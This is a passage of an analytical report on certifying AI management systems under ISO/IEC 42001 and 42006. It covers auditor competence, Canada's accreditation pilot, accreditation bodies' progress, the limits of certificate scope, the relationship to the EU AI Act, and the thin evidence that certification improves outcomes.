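To address this problem, 17021-1 requires certifiers to identify threats to their impartiality, including financial ones, consult interested parties about them and document their response. They must also examine their sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise their work. 42006 also requires insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to clients' turnover, so a certifier has to take seriously the risk of a claim over a bad audit. An accreditation body can check that certifiers meet these requirements.

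These rules should work fairly well against an individual auditor who wants to please a client, because someone else makes the certification decision. They are weaker when pleasing clients is the certifier's policy, because the reviewer and the decision-maker normally depend on the same fees as the auditor.

Minimum audit times limit one kind of leniency, but a certifier can still exploit the adjustments. A question in European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 20000-6* describes a certifier whose tool gave clients the maximum reduction of 30% in 95% of cases. In the example, the factors for shortening an audit added up to 70% and those for lengthening it to only 10%, so the net reduction easily reached the 30% limit. That example concerns IT service management, but the second method in 42006 also allows reductions of up to 30%.

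An accreditation body could look for this by comparing a certifier's calculations across all its clients. Having someone other than the client choose the certifier would be a more thorough remedy, but neither standard requires it.

The other doubt is whether one year of work related to AI is enough. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI certification as a new market, and a much higher requirement would leave very few qualified auditors. The year is also only a minimum, because the certifier has to set its own criteria for the technology and sector. For the CV tool, it should look for someone who understands language models. It can also bring in a technical expert, who advises the auditors but cannot act as an auditor.

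Even so, "related to AI systems" is vague. A year managing a chatbot rollout might count, but it would teach someone little about how to test a ranking model for bias. Until the temporary rule expires, even the team leader may never have taken part in an AI management system audit.

It is also unclear how much certifiers will use experts. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an expert's hours do not count towards the required audit time, so an expert is an extra cost. ISO/IEC 42006 describes its audit times as covering the work of the audit team and any experts on site, which suggests that the hours might count. If they do, bringing in an expert costs less but leaves less time for the auditors.

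One year is probably enough to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is most of stage 2, but it is less likely to be enough to challenge the company's technical judgement. Suppose the supplier's records show that it removed career gaps from the CV tool's inputs and then closed the matter. An inexperienced auditor might accept the correction as complete, while someone who had built such models would ask whether the tool could still work out the gaps from the job dates.

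## Accrediting the certifiers, and what a certificate shows

Accreditation bodies had to start judging AI certifiers before SC 42 had finished the rules for them. The Standards Council of Canada, the country's accreditation body, began building its programme while SC 42 was still drafting ISO/IEC 42001, and tested the draft on a real company first.

### The Canadian pilot

The Responsible AI Institute dates this pilot to 2023. The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) lists three participants. ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta, was the company being assessed. The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) acted as the certifier, and the Responsible AI Institute brought its own criteria for assessing AI products.

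The first track covered ATB as an organisation. ATB completed the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a tool that scores an algorithm on its intended use, its risks and the measures against them. EY then translated the draft of 42001 into specific controls and documents, and compared these with what ATB already did. After making improvements, ATB completed the government's assessment again. ATB's score for mitigating risks had gone up, and it decided to make the impact assessment a required practice.

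In the second track, the Responsible AI Institute assessed one product, a recommender system, against about 100 questions, and dropped or changed around five of them as a result. ATB picked this system because it directly affects customers. But the participants classed it as low-risk and adjusted the required scores to match, so they never tested the criteria on a higher-risk system, such as one that rejects loan applications.

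EY and ATB had the most trouble establishing whether ATB's list of AI models was complete. Teams outside the usual data groups build their own models, suppliers provide others, and ordinary business software increasingly comes with AI built in. An incomplete list is a serious problem for an audit because auditors can't sample unlisted systems. ATB also found it hard to get suppliers to accept the controls in the draft. Nobody was sure how to treat a company that manages its older models well but is less mature with generative AI.

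Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* reports that the Standards Council then accredited a certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. Elias Rafoul, who heads the Council's accreditation services, said the pilot had provided enough evidence to decide what competence to expect from a certifier and how to observe its audits. After ISO published 42006, the Council began moving MHM's accreditation to the final text, which it also uses to assess new applicants. Starting from a draft seems a reasonable risk, although the auditor in the pilot test of the standard was EY, not MHM.

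The Council also concluded that 42001 is "intentionally general" and that higher-risk uses need an additional scheme for their sector, with testable criteria and rules on sampling. Its models are the schemes for food safety and for tracking timber from forest to shop. A scheme for hiring tools might specify which groups of applicants to compare, how large a difference in rankings is acceptable, and how many software releases the auditor must check. The supplier of the CV-screening tool could then no longer set all these thresholds itself. But someone has to write such schemes, and people in the field would argue for years about the acceptable difference.

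### How far accreditation has spread

Other accreditation bodies also started before 42006 was published. The American body, ANAB, opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* mentions 15 applicants at an early stage. The Dutch body, RvA, accredited BSI in December 2024, according to BSI (2024). Singapore launched its programme on 17 February 2025 (Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*).

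Britain was slower. In September 2025 UKAS, the British accreditation body, had seven certifiers close to completion and another 12 in a second group. It observed their audits in the UK, the US, China and India. BSI was the first to finish, as ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported that November. LRQA has since announced its own accreditation, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reports ISOQAR's. UKAS has now closed the pilot and handles applications routinely, using 42006 alongside the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*).

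ANAB accredited DEKRA in November 2025 (DEKRA, 2025), DQS in February 2026 (DQS, 2026) and BSI in March. BSI (2026) describes its accreditation as the first triple accreditation of its kind. Italy's accreditation body accredited Bureau Veritas (*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026). Lagonsin (2026) reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers by September.

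The accredited certifiers in these announcements, plus MHM Advisory and the American certifier Schellman, total nine. The true number is probably higher, but there doesn't seem to be a worldwide count. Adding up the accreditation bodies' totals would overstate the number, because BSI alone would be counted three times.

Global ACI's official *ISO Survey 2025*, released in October 2026, includes ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for the first time. Organisations held more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates across all the surveyed standards at the end of 2025. About 2.95 million of these were for the quality, environmental management and workplace safety standards. The other standards combined account for the remaining 330,000 or so. ISO/IEC 42001 is new among them, so its share is probably small.

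The survey leaves out certificates from unaccredited certifiers. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, which competes with such firms, warns about their cheap offers.

A bill that Anthropic, the AI developer, circulated in the US Congress has no equivalent of accreditation. Evaluators of AI would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Accreditation is also voluntary for firms that certify under 42001, so an unaccredited firm can sell certificates, but a buyer who distrusts them can insist on an accredited one. If a law relied on evaluators' findings, the public would have no such choice, and a developer could look for the most lenient evaluator. Requiring a licence or accreditation would make that harder, but it would also reduce the number of evaluators at first, as Britain's slow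 start with accreditation suggests.

### Certificates older than the rules

Some well-known companies obtained certificates before ISO published 42006. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in November 2024. Anthropic (2025) announced another on 13 January 2025, six months before the standard came out. Schellman, accredited by ANAB, issued Anthropic's certificate.

The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 already applied to these audits, but certifiers had no common published minimum for how long an AI audit had to be or what auditors had to know about AI. Two accreditation bodies could therefore have expected different things.

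Anthropic's certificate could run until January 2028. A customer worried about an early certificate can ask whether the latest surveillance audit followed 42006. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

### Europe

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that a 42001 certificate does not automatically satisfy the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a company that follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) expects this presumption to come with the standards that Europe's own committee is drafting. A company with a 42001 system will have done much of the compliance work, but it will not have the presumption.

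Europe has begun adopting 42006 too, but so far only as a draft. DIN (2026), the German standards body, started its project in May and released the draft in August. Adoption will give European certifiers a common text, but a 42001 certificate still won't be evidence of legal compliance.

EN 18286 is the relevant document for that purpose. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI. In *EN 18286*, a BSI webinar on 21 July, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) said the standard was unpublished and not yet cited in the Official Journal. Under the extended deadlines they gave, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

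ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 overlap heavily on leadership, planning, staff and documents. The gaps in 42001 concern duties that apply to each AI system. Article 17 of the AI Act requires procedures for reporting serious incidents, dealing with the authorities and monitoring a product after its release. Naderi and colleagues find no counterpart in 42001 to the first two, and for the third they find only an evaluation of the organisation's performance. EN 18286 also defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. BSI sells certification and training, so it gains if customers decide they need both standards, but its comparison fits the wording of the Act.

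For most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own system. The claim in BSI's webinar slides that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI will have to undergo a third-party assessment is therefore too broad. The supplier of the CV tool could comply without an outside auditor, and a voluntary 42001 certificate might be the only independent check its customers ever see.

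### What the certificate leaves out

That check is limited. ANSI, whose subsidiary ANAB accredits certifiers, says that 42001 "does not certify products or services". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that a certificate does not show that any one system is safe, legal or fair. A company could follow its testing procedure exactly and still release a model that ranks older applicants unfairly, if the procedure didn't require comparing results by age.

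The certificate also applies only within its stated scope, which can be narrow. AWS's certificate covered four services when issued, including its Bedrock platform for building AI applications and a tool for transcribing speech, so customers of other AWS services could not rely on it. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* advises that a single department can count as the organisation for certification. A new company may qualify before it is fully operational if it can show that the procedures and policies are in place, but its customers would be relying on a system with hardly any track record.

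Companies don't always make these limits clear. Salesforce announced that it had "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation" for three named products, but accreditation is for certifiers. Salesforce obtained a certificate for the management system behind those products. A purchasing manager could easily read the announcement as approval of the products themselves, the misunderstanding that the disclaimer on the certificate should prevent.

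Other methods examine the AI system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* uses a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to assess a system's technical properties step by step. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) starts from the items in a 42001 audit and adds a separate diagnosis of how well the evidence supports confidence in the system. The diagnosis doesn't change the audit result, so a company could pass the audit and still get a poor diagnosis. The paper covers AI that controls physical machines and applies the method retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

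### The defence of certification, and the evidence

Defenders can reply that a process is worth checking because models change often. A test result describes one version of the CV tool, and the supplier may replace that version next month. An auditor who finds that the supplier retests every release has some evidence that later versions will be tested too. Costa says that clients also ask where their data is and what the company does with it. Auditing the organisation can answer those questions better than testing the model.

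Certifiers had no mature way to test AI products. Desmond recalled in *How the global test, inspection, and certification (TIC) sector is responding* that industry leaders at a summit in March 2024 admitted they were not entirely sure how to test AI for certification. They wondered, for example, how to test a system whose outputs might change with every new piece of data.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) argues more broadly that laws alone will not produce trust in AI, since people can distrust legal businesses, such as payday lenders. Much everyday trust depends on routine checks. For example, people buy coffee from strangers partly because food handlers have had safety training. The contributors include two EY partners who worked on the Canadian pilot.

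The coffee comparison is imperfect because food safety has clear aims and measurable limits. The report concedes that AI management standards don't make clear whether their purpose is safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. It argues that governments should set the aims because a standards committee is the wrong place to settle them. It also warns that without agreed aims, buyers won't be able to compare one certification with another. This large concession supports the Canadian call for sector schemes.

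Certified organisations are naturally positive about certification. Anthropic hopes that its certificate gives partners and the public further assurance of its commitment to safety. Kareem Sadek, a partner at KPMG Canada, says that certification gave the firm practical experience to share with clients who face the same questions (KPMG Canada, 2026). KPMG sells advice to those clients, so the certificate is useful to it whether or not its AI has become safer.

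SC 42 devoted a session to such accounts at one of its June workshops, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Kimberly Lucy, a director of standards at Microsoft, presented testimonials from around the world on the use of 42001, under the heading "Enabling Responsible AI Adoption through Certification". Testimonials can help other companies prepare, but the sample is skewed, since a company that failed its audit or gave up halfway because of the cost has little reason to volunteer one.

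There is little research on the effects of adopting 42001. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how a British company fitted the standard into its existing systems for information security and quality, and chose metrics for monitoring its AI assistant. This is useful to anyone attempting the same, but it doesn't measure whether the standard improved the assistant. *CORTEX* (2025) cites work by Biroğul as showing that adoption can improve ethical governance and readiness for digital change. Those are improvements in how an organisation runs itself, and they may not benefit the people its AI affects.

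No published study seems to compare AI incidents or complaints at certified organisations with those at similar uncertified ones. None seems to test whether certificates make customers more willing to adopt AI, which Diab's claim about confidence implies.

The before-and-after scores from Canada are the closest thing to outcome evidence, but they are weak because they come from one company, with no comparison group, working with a draft of the standard. The government's tool gives credit for measures against risk, and 42001 requires a company to adopt such measures, so a better score was likely even if customers noticed no difference. EY also helped ATB towards compliance, which the Standards Council acknowledges a certifier would not normally do, so some of the improvement may be due to EY's advice.
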